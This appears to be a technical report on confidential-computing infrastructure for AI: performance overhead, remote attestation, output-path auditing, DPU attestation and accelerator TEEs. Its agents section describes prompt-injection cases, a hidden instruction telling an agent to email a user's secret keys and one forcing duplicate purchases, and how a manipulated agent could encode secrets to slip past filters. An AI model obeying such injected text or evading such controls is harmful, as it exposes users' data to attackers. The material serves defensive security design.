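Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured the overhead of TDX and the GPU's confidential mode on a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with and without these protections, using the same GPUs and disks. NVIDIA ran a similar comparison on its HGX B300.

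| Test | GPUs | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on standard SGLang, an open-source inference server | 1 B200 | 34% to 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B on modified SGLang, 256-token answers | 1 B200 | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token answers | 4 B200s | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token answers | 8 B200s | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 256-token answers | 8 B200s | 14.4% |
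| NVIDIA's test: Qwen3.5-397B, 1,024-token prompts and answers | HGX B300 | 2.0% to 7.5% |
| NVIDIA's test: Qwen3.5-397B, 8,192-token prompts, 1,024-token answers | HGX B300 | 1.0% to 3.6% |

The large loss on a single GPU comes mainly from the software. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for the copy, and GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57% with 64 simultaneous requests. The modified version hands the copying to a separate worker, which removes nearly all the loss. Its median loss across other prompt and answer lengths was 1.2%, and the largest was 6.5%.

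Sending commands to the GPU also takes longer in confidential mode, at 15.7 microseconds per submission instead of 3.45. A server can reduce this delay by recording a series of commands as one "CUDA graph" and submitting them together. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

Asad and Grunseid propose a simple formula for the extra time:

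extra time per step = number of submissions × about 12 microseconds

The estimate of 12 microseconds per command matched the researchers' vLLM test well. For the 181 separate commands in the synthetic test, it predicts about 2.2 milliseconds, but the measured difference was 3.7 milliseconds. It is safer to treat 12 microseconds as a minimum, as the researchers also advise, particularly since the delay rose to about 31 microseconds with eight GPUs in confidential mode.

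Software changes can't remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. Encryption reduced the speed of direct copies between GPUs by 11% to 18%. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, so a long answer spreads this delay over more tokens. In one series of tests on MiniMax-M2.7, the slowdown fell from 14.4% with 256-token answers to 1.1% with 2,048-token answers. Most of these tests ran only once, and their results could be off by about two percentage points. Training requires more communication between the GPUs, and took 11% to 13% longer in two tests and 24% longer in a third that used lower-precision numbers.

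NVIDIA summarizes its results as up to 98% of normal performance, but its measurements range from 92.5% to 99%. NVIDIA and Asad and Grunseid both tested Qwen3.5-397B with 32 simultaneous requests and prompts of about 8,000 tokens. NVIDIA measured a performance loss of 1.0%, while Asad and Grunseid measured 8.3%. The two tests used different GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid generated shorter answers and turned off two optimizations to isolate other effects. Short answers or unmodified software can reduce performance far more than in the headline results, so a provider planning capacity should test its own workload.

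Loading a model is also slower, because the weights must cross the encrypted PCIe link. Asad and Grunseid give speeds for this link of about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. At these speeds, transferring a 140 GB model to a single GPU would take 14 or 40 seconds instead of about 3. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation or starting the confidential VM takes, but a server normally does both only once, when it starts.

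## Can attestation show where a model's outputs go?

Attestation can show that a response came from an approved machine, if the client ties its connection or the response to a key in the machine's attestation report. It can't directly show that the machine didn't also send the data elsewhere. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because approved software inside the confidential VM reads the prompt as plaintext and could copy it to anyone. To know where the data went, a user has to rely on someone having read the measured code and its network rules.

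### Tying a connection to a report

A genuine report doesn't show which machine is at the other end of a user's connection. A dishonest operator could keep one approved machine, pass its report to every user, and process their prompts on an ordinary server. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the operator can forward it to the approved machine and get back a fresh report.

The remedy is to put a hash of a public key in the report's 64 guest-supplied bytes, while the private key stays inside the confidential VM. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs*, which describes one implementation, uses this formula:

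report data = SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce)

A SHA3-512 hash is exactly 64 bytes long, so it fills the field. An operator who wants to read the prompt has to offer the user a different public key, and the hash of that key won't match the report. The approved machine won't produce a report for that key unless its measured software accepts keys from outside, so a code reviewer has to check that the software doesn't accept them.

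Client software can compare the attested key with the server's key in TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic, but code running in a web browser can't. Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* describes an alternative in which the client encrypts the body of each request directly to an attested key. The headers stay readable, so a company can put its own server between the client and the attested server to add an API key or limit usage without seeing the prompts. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, uses a similar method called Oblivious HTTP. According to Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*, the load balancer and the network have access only to routing headers and encrypted text.

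If the report is tied to a long-lived key, someone who steals the private key can forward nonces to the real machine and impersonate it. Designers can instead tie the report to a secret that both ends derive for one connection, which makes a report from an earlier connection useless. Flashbots' *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance* says this method gives fresher evidence but rejects it for large services where delay matters, and returns to certificate keys combined with ordinary web certificates. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a vendor's blog post, reports the researcher Sardar's conclusion that attesting after the connection's keys exist gives the strongest binding. The IETF's draft of a common standard, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026), requires the TEE to hold the key that identifies the server.

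### The checks one client makes

Cohere gives customers a small proxy program to run on their own side. Suppose a law firm wants a summary of a confidential contract, and the model runs on an AMD machine. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists what the proxy does before it sends the contract:

1. It creates a nonce and fetches the service's public key together with the attestation evidence.
2. It follows the CPU report's signature to AMD's root certificate, and has NVIDIA's attestation service check the GPU evidence.
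3. It compares the measured software with the approved values in a policy that Cohere publishes.
4. It confirms that the evidence covers the public key.
5. It confirms that the evidence contains its own nonce.

If everything passes, the proxy encrypts the contract to that key and sends it. Otherwise it refuses to connect. Each kind of cheating fails at a different point:

| What a dishonest operator tries | What exposes it |
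|---|---|
| Writing a false report | The signature doesn't lead to AMD's root |
| Starting altered software | The measurements don't match the policy |
| Showing an approved machine's report but substituting another encryption key | The evidence doesn't cover the key |
| Replaying a report from last month | The nonce is wrong |

Cohere also puts a green shield next to each protected model in its web app. Clicking it shows details including the debug setting, firmware versions and policy result. Cohere warns that this display is only informational, because nothing ties it to the customer's connection. The details could accurately describe a real protected machine while the contract goes to a different server. A lawyer who looks at the shield and then sends the contract through another program has seen the results of the hardware and software checks, but has no evidence about who holds the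 decryption key.

On Intel machines, Intel's attestation service checks the evidence and issues a token that expires after a few minutes. The proxy checks the token's signature and expiry instead of sending a nonce of its own. This saves work, but the customer has to accept evidence that may be a few minutes old.

Attestation systems can easily leave out freshness guarantees. The security company Trail of Bits audited Private Processing, Meta's system for running AI features on WhatsApp messages in confidential VMs. The audit report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), found that remote attestation lacked freshness guarantees.

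### Responses that a later reader can check

An encrypted connection can prove that a response came from the server, but only to the client that opened the connection. The client can't prove this to a court or an auditor, because both ends share the same encryption keys and the client could have written the response itself.

A signed receipt can link a response to an attested service. The service described in Phala's *Attestation* publishes a set of keys, some for encrypting traffic and some for signing receipts. Its TDX quote covers the client's nonce and a digest of these keys. The receipt for a response contains the same digest. Someone checking the receipt later recomputes the digest from the published keys, confirms that the quote covers it, and verifies the receipt's signature with one of the signing keys. If several machines provide the service, they also have to find the quote for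 the machine that signed the receipt. Cohere includes with every response an attestation certificate that the customer's application can check.

Receipts are harder to verify long after they are issued. Phala's reports carry an expiry time, and a client must check that it hasn't passed. If a reader opens the file a year later, the report has expired, and the nonce in the quote was chosen by someone else. The reader can still confirm that the signing key belonged to an attested machine, but not when the machine used it. Someone who later extracted the key could sign a fake response and backdate it. An independent timestamp on the receipt would help guard against this.

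The receipt may also come from a different machine than the reader expects. Phala's report identifies the gateway that receives requests, so proof that a particular model produced the text depends on how the gateway's measured code checks the machine behind it. Tinfoil's router rechecks its model servers periodically and whenever a server's encryption key changes, and each response has a header naming the server that produced it. Prem, another seller of confidential inference, cautions that attestation doesn't prove every detail of scheduling, load balancing or billing behind its service.

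A server could sign a response, return it to the user, and secretly send the same text to any number of third parties, and the signature would still be valid.

### Why the report lists no destinations

SEV-SNP reports and TDX quotes have no field that lists the addresses a machine has sent data to or could send data to. When software in the VM copies data into shared memory for the network card, the processor can't distinguish a customer's prompt from an ordinary web request.

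The evidence therefore has to come from the code. A reviewer finds every route by which the approved software could release data, and the launch measurement then shows that the machine started that software. The most thorough published set of rules is probably Apple's, for the servers that handle AI requests too large for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original version, on Apple's own chips. Other services close some of the same routes:

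| Route | Rule in the measured software | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator's session | No remote shell and no debugging tools | Apple |
| Logs and performance data | No general-purpose logging; only fields that Apple specified and audited in advance | Apple |
| Data left on disk | The disk's encryption key changes at every reboot, and nobody keeps the old one | Apple |
| Software added later | Only approved containers and processes can run | Cohere |
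| Billing | Records contain token counts but no text | Tinfoil |

Apple's devices send data only to machines whose measurements appear in a public log. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if an update replaces it. For up to three months, a phone may therefore send data to machines running software that no outsider has been able to inspect. Researchers also have to work mostly from compiled programs, because Apple publishes only part of the source code.

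Apple has since extended the system to Google's data centres, with Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. The extension, described in Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, keeps the same privacy requirements and adds a separate confidential VM to hold the attested keys, so someone who breaks into the inference software shouldn't be able to steal them.

A few seconds after each response, Tinfoil's router sends the company a billing record with the number of tokens, the model, the time, the customer's API key and several identifiers. Tinfoil openly describes this as an outbound channel. A small change to the code that assembles the record could add the prompt. Like any back door in a published release, that change would be caught only if someone noticed it in the source code.

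Trail of Bits found that Meta's system didn't mask the size of the model's output, so an observer on the network could estimate the length of an answer without decrypting it.

### Network rules as evidence

Reading all the code in an inference server and its libraries takes a lot of work. Forcing all traffic through a firewall or proxy inside the confidential VM reduces that work, because the reviewer can concentrate on that one component.

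A rules file might permit two destinations, a key service and a billing service, and block all others. The file's hash goes into the kernel command line, which the launch measurement covers, so clients can check the policy. If the operator adds a log collector as a third destination, the hash and the measurement both change, and clients refuse to connect.

This works only if the measured software starts the firewall before the inference server and gives the server no permission to change the rules. The measured code also has to verify the destination's certificate or attestation, because the host controls the network and could give the VM its own machine's address when the VM looks up the billing service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list unencrypted address lookups and failure to validate certificates among the weaknesses an attacker could use.

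It also matters where the rules are. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the protected program can reach the outside world only through one tunnel to the host. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a file called vsock-proxy.yaml lists the services that the program may contact through that tunnel. They warn that this list may be too permissive or out of date. The proxy runs on the host, outside the protected environment, so the measurement of the protected program doesn't cover the file. The list can contain a program that misbehaves by accident, but it proves nothing to a user who distrusts the operator. (A network card with its own processor can apply rules outside the server too.)

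If the measured file contains no destinations, only an instruction to download the current list at startup, the measurement is the same whatever the list contains. Similarly, if a setting lets an administrator turn on detailed logging over the network, the measurement is the same whether that logging is on or off.

Meta's system had a flaw of this kind. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that, after the measurement, the system loaded configuration files with environment variables. These are named settings that programs read when they start, and on Linux one of them can name a library of code for a program to load before its own. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* explains that an attacker could have run malicious code in the VM and sent data out while the attestation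 stayed valid.

This was one of 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, that Trail of Bits found before the launch. A client checking Meta's attestation reports could not have discovered it, because every measurement was correct. An earlier review by NCC Group (2025) also covered the logging, metrics and sandboxing inside Meta's confidential VMs. Audits like these are a large part of the evidence for the claim that data goes nowhere else, and the attestation report shows that the audited version is the one running. Trail of Bits also objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce Meta's VM image, which makes it harder to check that the two versions match.

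### What RAND, Pattern Labs and Anthropic require

RAND's framework for protecting model weights has five levels. The fourth is meant to withstand attackers such as state-sponsored groups. From that level up, the TEE may run only prespecified, audited and signed code that "outputs only the model response". The code must not release the weights, their encryption key, or anything else the model didn't directly output.

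Pattern Labs and Anthropic call their version containment and apply it to both the model's owner and the user. The owner must be able to audit the path of the weights and confirm that nothing copies or logs them outside the protected boundary. The same ability is optional for the user's data. Without it, the data might still be safe, but the user has to trust the model's owner. All parties must be able to audit the source code and be assured that the running program matches it, for example through a reproducible build.

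NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what its design for confidential AI doesn't stop, and most of the list concerns the output path. An audit of the kind that RAND and Pattern Labs and Anthropic demand would help with some of these threats:

| Threat outside NVIDIA's design | Would an audit of the measured code help? |
|---|---|
| The application logs prompts or responses | Yes, if the auditor reads the application and its settings |
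| The model provider supplies a malicious VM image | Yes, if the auditor is independent of the provider and can match the image to its source |
| The inference code has a vulnerability | Partly, since auditors miss bugs |
| Someone compromises an administrator of attestation or key release | No, because that person could approve a different image |
| Side channels or physical attacks | Very little |

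NVIDIA suggests that instead of reading all of each other's code, the parties can agree on signed software, permitted network paths, logging rules and a policy for releasing keys. It adds that high-assurance systems may still need a source review or an outside audit, especially where code handles customers' data. For the output path, the stricter position of Pattern Labs and Anthropic is more convincing, because someone still has to confirm that the measured software enforces the agreed logging rules. NVIDIA's design also leaves the delivery and storage of responses to the business that owns the data, so no report from the model server will show whether that business's own gateway logs them.

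Even a program that outputs only the model's response could leak weights, because an attacker who controls or manipulates the program might hide pieces of them in ordinary-looking answers. RAND therefore also recommends a limit that doesn't depend on software, in which hardware such as low-bandwidth cables restricts all output from the protected site to a small share of the weights' size per year, perhaps 5%. For a 1 TB model, that would be 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 KB per second. At four bytes per token, everyone using the site would share roughly 400 tokens per second, which might be enough for a single server but not for a commercial data centre. RAND acknowledges that the right threshold needs more research.

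RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings with strict internal partitions and data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. An inspector could trace part of the output path in such a building by looking at the wiring. The paper recommends these buildings for national security and emergency response, since their fixed software and limited connections would make them unsuitable for most other uses.

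These limits protect the weights much better than they protect the prompts, because a stolen prompt may be only a few hundred bytes long and would fit within any limit that still lets the model answer.

### Agents that call outside tools

An AI agent has to send data elsewhere to do its job. It might search the web, query a company's database or send an email, and each request can contain part of the user's prompt. The rule that only the response may leave would block these requests.

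*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) proposes Omega, a system that controls these requests one at a time. It runs many agents in one SEV-SNP confidential VM with an H100 GPU. The agents have no network access of their own, so they pass each request to a separate component, the orchestrator, which checks it against a policy and either forwards or rejects it. The policy can restrict the destination, the function the agent calls there, the contents of the request and the number of calls, and it can also require the user's approval.

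In one of their examples, an agent reads a file in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to email the user's secret keys to an outside address. The agent may well follow it, since language models often can't distinguish such text from a genuine instruction, but the orchestrator blocks the email if the recipient isn't on the user's list. In another, hidden text tells a shopping agent to buy guitars only in pairs, and a limit of one purchase stops the second order.

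The evidence for the user builds up in stages:

1. The user sends a nonce. Omega puts the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a new public key into the CPU report, so that one signature covers all three.
2. The user checks the reports, agrees on an encryption key with Omega, and sends a task with a policy.
3. Omega runs the task and records each tool call and policy decision in a log that reveals later tampering.
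4. It returns the result and the relevant part of the log, with an attestation that covers the model, the agent's code, the input, the policy and the result.

This log nearly provides the missing list of destinations. The measured software writes the log, rather than the processor, so the log is only as reliable as that software. In the tests, attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, but Omega can reuse much of this work. Attesting the input and output added about 0.2 seconds.

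The prototype lacks an important part of the design. Bodea and colleagues hadn't yet built the separation that uses SEV-SNP's privilege levels to keep a compromised agent away from the orchestrator's memory. They estimate that it would add at most 0.03% to the running time, but they ran their tests without it, so its security remains untested. They also used Tamarin, the program for finding attacks on message exchanges, to prove properties of the attestation protocol. The proof doesn't cover the policies that users write.

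Data can still leak through a permitted destination. If the policy allows web searches, a manipulated agent could put a customer's name or a password into a search query. The policy can reject requests that match a pattern, but an agent could spell the password backwards or encode it in some other way to avoid a match. Requiring the user's approval is safer, though people who have to approve dozens of requests will probably stop reading them.

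Omega has no control over the data once it arrives. Bodea and colleagues suggest attesting the tools too, which would let a user check the code that receives a request. An ordinary website or commercial API doesn't provide an attestation report, so the log can show that the agent sent the data there, but the user has to trust the company that runs the service with what happens to the data afterwards.

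## What can a DPU or network card attest?

A recent NVIDIA DPU or network card can prove that it is genuine and which firmware it runs. No public source shows that its signed measurements cover the filtering rules it applies, the operating system on a DPU, or the amount of traffic that has passed through it. A provider may well use a DPU to limit what leaves a server, but a customer can't yet verify that limit from the DPU's attestation report.

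### A second computer in front of the server

A DPU sits between the server and the network. According to WWT, a company that builds IT systems for businesses, NVIDIA's newest model, BlueField-4, has 64 Arm cores, 128 GB of memory, a 512 GB solid-state disk and a network speed of 800 gigabits per second. The previous model, BlueField-3, has 16 cores.

The card is a natural place to restrict traffic, because every packet on its connection has to cross it and the host need not control the software that runs on it. NVIDIA describes the card as isolating security services from the host. A firewall inside a confidential VM has the advantage that the launch measurement can cover its rules, but an intruder who takes over the VM might switch it off. A rule on the DPU would still apply. (Amazon's Nitro cards also move network control off the host.)

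NVIDIA (2026) uses BlueField-4 in this way for AI agents. Its Sentry software runs on the card and controls which models, tools and data an agent can use. In the reference design, an agent can reach the model only through the card. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its boundary.

A DPU may control only part of a server's traffic. Large AI clusters have a front-end network for users and applications, and a separate, faster network that connects GPUs in different servers. According to NVIDIA, cloud providers manage the front-end network with DPUs, while cards called SuperNICs handle the GPU network. A traffic limit enforced by the DPU would therefore miss data that goes to another server over the GPU network and leaves from there. In the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, a design called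 BlueField Astra connects the DPU directly to the SuperNICs so that the DPU can control them too. NVIDIA describes this as the first time the DPU controls all network traffic to and from the compute node.

### What the cards measure and sign

The cards use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard with commands for requesting a device's certificates and signed measurements. NVIDIA supports it on ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, the BlueField-3 DPU and the NVLink 6 switch chip. DPU support is fairly new. The revision history of NVIDIA's attestation document begins in August 2023, and an earlier edition listed BlueField-3 measurements as a future feature.

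NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* gives the commands for a BlueField card. They go through its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer for managing hardware remotely:

1. The verifier asks the BMC which components can attest. It gets two names: the DPU's Platform Security Controller, which stores measurements of the Arm and network parts, and a separate root of trust for the BMC itself.
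2. The verifier downloads the certificate chain of the component it wants to check.
3. It sends a 32-byte nonce and, if it doesn't want everything, the numbers of the measurements it wants.
4. The component signs the measurements, and the verifier downloads them.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.

The example commands log in to the BMC as its root user. A cloud provider is unlikely to give customers that access, so customers would need the provider to forward the request, and the provider could refuse.

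The key that signs the measurements depends on the firmware, as it does on NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates. NVIDIA installs the fourth in write-protected memory during production, and the card creates the last two at every boot. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware, and the sixth contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The sixth certificate's private key signs the measurements.

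BlueField-3 has 11 measurements, according to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements*:

| Number | What the card reports | Does NVIDIA publish a reference value? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version of the measurement format | Yes |
| 2 | Hash of the Platform Security Controller's firmware | Yes |
| 3 | Hash of the network firmware | Yes |
| 4 | Hash of the Arm firmware | Yes |
| 5, 6 | Hashes of the rollback counters for the network and Arm parts, which guard against a return to old firmware | No |
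| 7, 8 | Hashes of the security configuration of the network and Arm parts | No |
| 9, 10 | Hashes of the security configuration of the Platform Security Controller's initial code and later firmware | No |
| 11 | Manufacturer and device type | Yes |

NVIDIA publishes the reference values in files called Concise Reference Integrity Manifests (CoRIMs). Its online service has them for BlueField-3 and the three ConnectX models, and the ConnectX files also come with the official firmware releases. The six BlueField-3 measurements without a reference value are "instance-based", which presumably means they differ from card to card. A verifier could compare them with an earlier reading from the same card, but that shows only whether something has changed.

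The manifest for the ConnectX-7 network card contains hashes of four boot stages. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* adds hashes of the firmware's configuration, several version numbers and, in recent versions, the status of debug tokens, which unlock support and debugging functions. For each token, the card reports whether it is in use and whether anyone has applied it since the last reset. A verifier can therefore detect some debugging that has already stopped.

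### Rules and traffic

None of these lists has an entry for a filtering rule, a rate limit or a traffic counter. The ConnectX-8 configuration hashes are unlikely to cover an operator's own rules, because NVIDIA publishes reference values for them and can't know each operator's rules in advance. The BlueField-3 security configuration hashes are harder to rule out because they have no published values, but NVIDIA classifies them as hardware configuration, so they are also unlikely to cover network rules.

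NVIDIA describes the "Arm firmware" entry only as a hash of the firmware, so a customer shouldn't assume that it covers anything that starts later. The software that starts later normally includes an operating system, such as Linux, and the programs on it that set the rules. NVIDIA documents a firmware TPM for BlueField-3, which depends on a setting in the boot menu. A TPM could in principle record the operating system as it starts, but no public source shows customers receiving such a record from a DPU.

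The summary in NVIDIA's post about Sentry mentions "attested telemetry" and tamper-evident records on BlueField-4. These could eventually provide evidence about traffic. But NVIDIA's attestation document doesn't offer reference values for BlueField-4, so outsiders would have trouble checking the software that produces the records.

NVIDIA's reference design for confidential inference doesn't use evidence from the DPU. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists evidence about the CPU, the GPU, the guest image and the approved launch configuration. It also requires the operator to block administration ports on the inference service, but doesn't include this in the evidence.

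A provider who shows a valid report from a network card might want customers to draw any of three conclusions from it:

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Available from the card? |
|---|---|---|
| This card runs genuine firmware | Signed measurements that match NVIDIA's reference values | Yes, on the models listed above |
| This card enforced this rule | Evidence about the DPU's operating system, the rule and any changes to it during the period | No public source shows this |
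| Nothing else left the building | The same evidence for every exit, plus an inspection of cables, disks and people | No, since a card can't observe traffic that bypasses it |

### What a rate limit would have to prove

Suppose a provider promises that a DPU limits how fast data can leave a server, so that nobody can quickly steal the model. A model of 554 GB contains 554 × 10⁹ × 8 = 4.432 × 10¹² bits. Dividing by the speed gives the time to send it:

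| Speed | Time to send the model |
|---|---|
| 800 Gbit/s, the full speed of BlueField-4 | 5.5 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 74 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 51 days |

At 1 Mbit/s, a security team would have weeks to notice the theft. The server could still do some useful work. That rate is 125,000 bytes per second, enough for 500 tokens per second if each token goes out in its own message of about 250 bytes.

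But a limit of 1 Mbit/s only delays a patient thief. Over a year, it allows about 3.9 TB, or seven copies of the model. RAND suggests a limit of 5% of the model a year, which would allow about 28 GB, roughly 140 times less. A thief could also quantize the model to half its size and finish in 26 days. A thief who controls 1,000 servers with the same model and the same limit could send a different piece from each and extract the full-size model in 74 minutes. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole site.

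A customer would need evidence about several things before relying on the limit:

| What needs evidence | What could go wrong without it | Public evidence today |
|---|---|---|
| The card's firmware | Modified firmware ignores the limit | Signed measurements on the listed models |
| The DPU's operating system and control software | Altered software reports a limit but doesn't apply it | None found |
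| The rule and its history | The operator lifts the limit for 74 minutes and then restores it | None found |
| A signed count of bytes, including any resets | The customer can't tell how much data left | None found |
| The card's position in the server | The report comes from a card in another machine | No entry in the BlueField-3 list identifies the server |
| Every other network card | The data leaves over the GPU network | Firmware evidence for ConnectX cards, but not a list of the cards present |
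| Management interfaces | The data leaves through an administrator's connection | Firmware evidence for some controllers |

Management interfaces are easy to forget because customer traffic doesn't normally use them. A server's BMC usually has a separate network connection so that administrators can reach it when the main system is off. If the BMC can read data from the server, it could send that data out without going through the DPU's main port. The DPU also has its own management port, which Astra's operators use to set network policies. Someone who took over that port could probably remove the limit.

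On some systems, these controllers can attest too. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* describes external roots of trust, which are separate components that each supply measurements of one protected part, such as the BMC or the CPU's boot firmware. These measurements help detect altered BMC firmware, but genuine firmware still accepts commands from an administrator who logs in with the right password. The customer would also want the provider to disconnect the BMC's network or put it behind the same limit, and someone would have to inspect the wiring to confirm this.

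### What the card can learn from encrypted traffic

When a customer encrypts a prompt to a key inside the confidential VM, the DPU handles only encrypted data. It can record each packet's remote network address, size and time, but it can't determine whether an outgoing packet contains an answer, a copy of another customer's prompt or part of the weights.

The addresses may not reveal much either, because many services put a load balancer in front of their servers. The DPU might then see only the load balancer's address, not where the data goes next. A limit on volume is more useful because it works without decrypting anything, but it does little to stop prompts from being sent out, since a 2,000-byte prompt takes only 16 milliseconds to send even at 1 Mbit/s.

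A card that inspects content has to decrypt it first. Sentry's gateway, DOCA Tower, ends the TLS connection on the DPU and checks the agent's requests against the operator's rules. This makes sense for a company that wants to supervise its own agents. In a service that promises to keep prompts secret from its operator, the same design would put plaintext prompts on the DPU, and customers would need evidence about both the inference server and the DPU's software.

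Sentry also reads memory from the agent's environment to look for signs of tampering. A confidential VM would probably block these reads, because the CPU keeps other devices out of the VM's private memory. Operators who want both protections may have to do this monitoring with measured software inside the VM.

### Attacks from beneath the operating system

A DPU that can monitor a server can also be used to attack it. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of such an attack, which changed a model's weights in memory on an NVIDIA platform and was not visible to traditional security tools. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes NVIDIA as its partner in the work.

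*AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN report published by Scripps News, describes a model that gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan after the tampering. In another test, a model told a user with chest pain to stay home instead of going to the hospital. The researchers say the attack takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing.

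The attacker generally needs network access to a DPU or a BMC, and some of the server's security settings have to be off. NVIDIA told CNN that it found nothing in the scenarios that the industry didn't already know, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN, also considered the attack fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks, in which a device reads or writes a computer's memory without going through its operating system. He saw no reason to doubt the results. The attack is therefore good evidence of what a compromised card can do on a poorly configured server, but it doesn't show that every server with a DPU is vulnerable.

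A model digest would not reveal this kind of tampering because it happens after the server has checked the weights. The confidential VM and the GPU's confidential-computing mode are meant to block it, so customers worried about it should check that both are on.

The DPU's own defences can also fail. In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael bypass BlueField-3's secure boot, install malicious code that runs during the DPU's boot, and then attack the host's memory from the card. If such code starts after the firmware that the card measures, the signed hashes could still match NVIDIA's reference values. An attacker with that much control could probably also remove a rate limit while the card still reported genuine firmware.

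## Which AI accelerators cannot attest, and what stands in for it?

Few AI accelerators other than NVIDIA's recent data-centre and workstation GPUs can give an outsider signed evidence about themselves. For those that cannot, providers usually protect the machine around the accelerator, and the CPU or the provider supplies the signature. Researchers have also tried to check a GPU by timing it very precisely, which needs no signature from the chip.

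### Availability in December 2026

*Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey and covers 51 designs for accelerator TEEs and the 44 accelerators used in them. Only three of the 44 had complete attestation from their vendor: NVIDIA's H100, Huawei's Ascend 910A and Graphcore's GC200. Researchers had added some form of attestation to seven more, mostly FPGAs, which are chips with reprogrammable circuits. The other 34 had none. These counts don't show how common attestation is in data centres, because the 44 include old gaming cards and chips that researchers only simulated.

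*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1 apparently from early 2026, concludes from public documentation that, among the chips leading AI companies use, only NVIDIA's offered confidential computing on the accelerator itself. One of its tests is whether a chip encrypts its own memory. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium fail that test, but so does NVIDIA's H100, which relies on a hardware barrier to keep the host out. More useful tests are whether anything blocks the host and whether an outsider can verify that it does.

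Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page lists a new TPU for confidential inference as "coming soon". Alpay and Alpay (2026) state in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't cover its consumer Blackwell cards.

In the table, "no" means a source reports the feature as missing. "Undocumented" means public descriptions of the product don't mention it, so the chip might still have it. "Unclear" means the evidence in the last column is inconclusive.

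| Accelerator | Does the chip sign its own report? | Is its memory protected from the host? | Can outsiders verify this? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100, H200, B200, B300, RTX PRO 6000 | Yes | Yes, in confidential-computing mode | Yes, with NVIDIA's certificates and reference values | NVIDIA, 2026 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | Unclear | NVIDIA advertises rack-wide protection | Unclear | NVIDIA, 2026 |
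| NVIDIA A100 | No | No built-in protection | No | Wang and colleagues, 2026 |
| NVIDIA consumer cards, such as the RTX 5090 | No | No built-in protection | No | Alpay and Alpay, 2026 |
| NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin | No | Unclear | No | Wang and colleagues, 2026 |
| AMD Instinct | Undocumented | Possible through a protected link to an AMD CPU | Undocumented | elsiejang1, early 2026 |
| Google TPU, up to the seventh generation | No, according to a Google representative | Google describes protection in one of its own services | Only auditors whom Google admits | Statements from October and November 2025 |
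| Google TPU 8tx | Undocumented | Google advertises it | Not yet on sale | Google Cloud, late 2026 |
| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | Undocumented | By AWS's platform, not the chip | Only through evidence that AWS signs | elsiejang1, early 2026 |
| Intel Gaudi | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not in Wang and colleagues' survey |
| Huawei Ascend 910A | Yes | Yes, in a design called GuardAIn | Unclear | Wang and colleagues, 2026 |
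| Enflame S60 | No | No built-in protection | No | Wang and colleagues, 2026 |
| Newer Ascend chips and other Chinese accelerators | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not in Wang and colleagues' survey |

The entries for AMD and AWS are the most likely to be out of date because they depend on one secondary source. Wang and colleagues report that AMD plans to build Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, into future GPUs.

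Accelerators can lack different parts of attestation. If a chip has no root of trust, or nobody certifies it, an attacker can substitute an imitation. If nothing records the boot sequence, or nobody publishes reference values, malicious firmware can start undetected. Some research designs authenticate each command sent to an accelerator separately. But a neural network runs its operations in a fixed order, so a host that can't forge commands might still change the result by reordering genuine ones.

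Adding all this to an existing product takes work. Wang and colleagues counted 9,612 lines of code for confidential computing on the H100 in NVIDIA's open-source driver, about a third of them for attestation. That is less than 1% of the driver's 1.4 million lines, but the vendor also has to put a key in every chip and keep publishing reference values.

### Attaching an accelerator to a CPU's TEE

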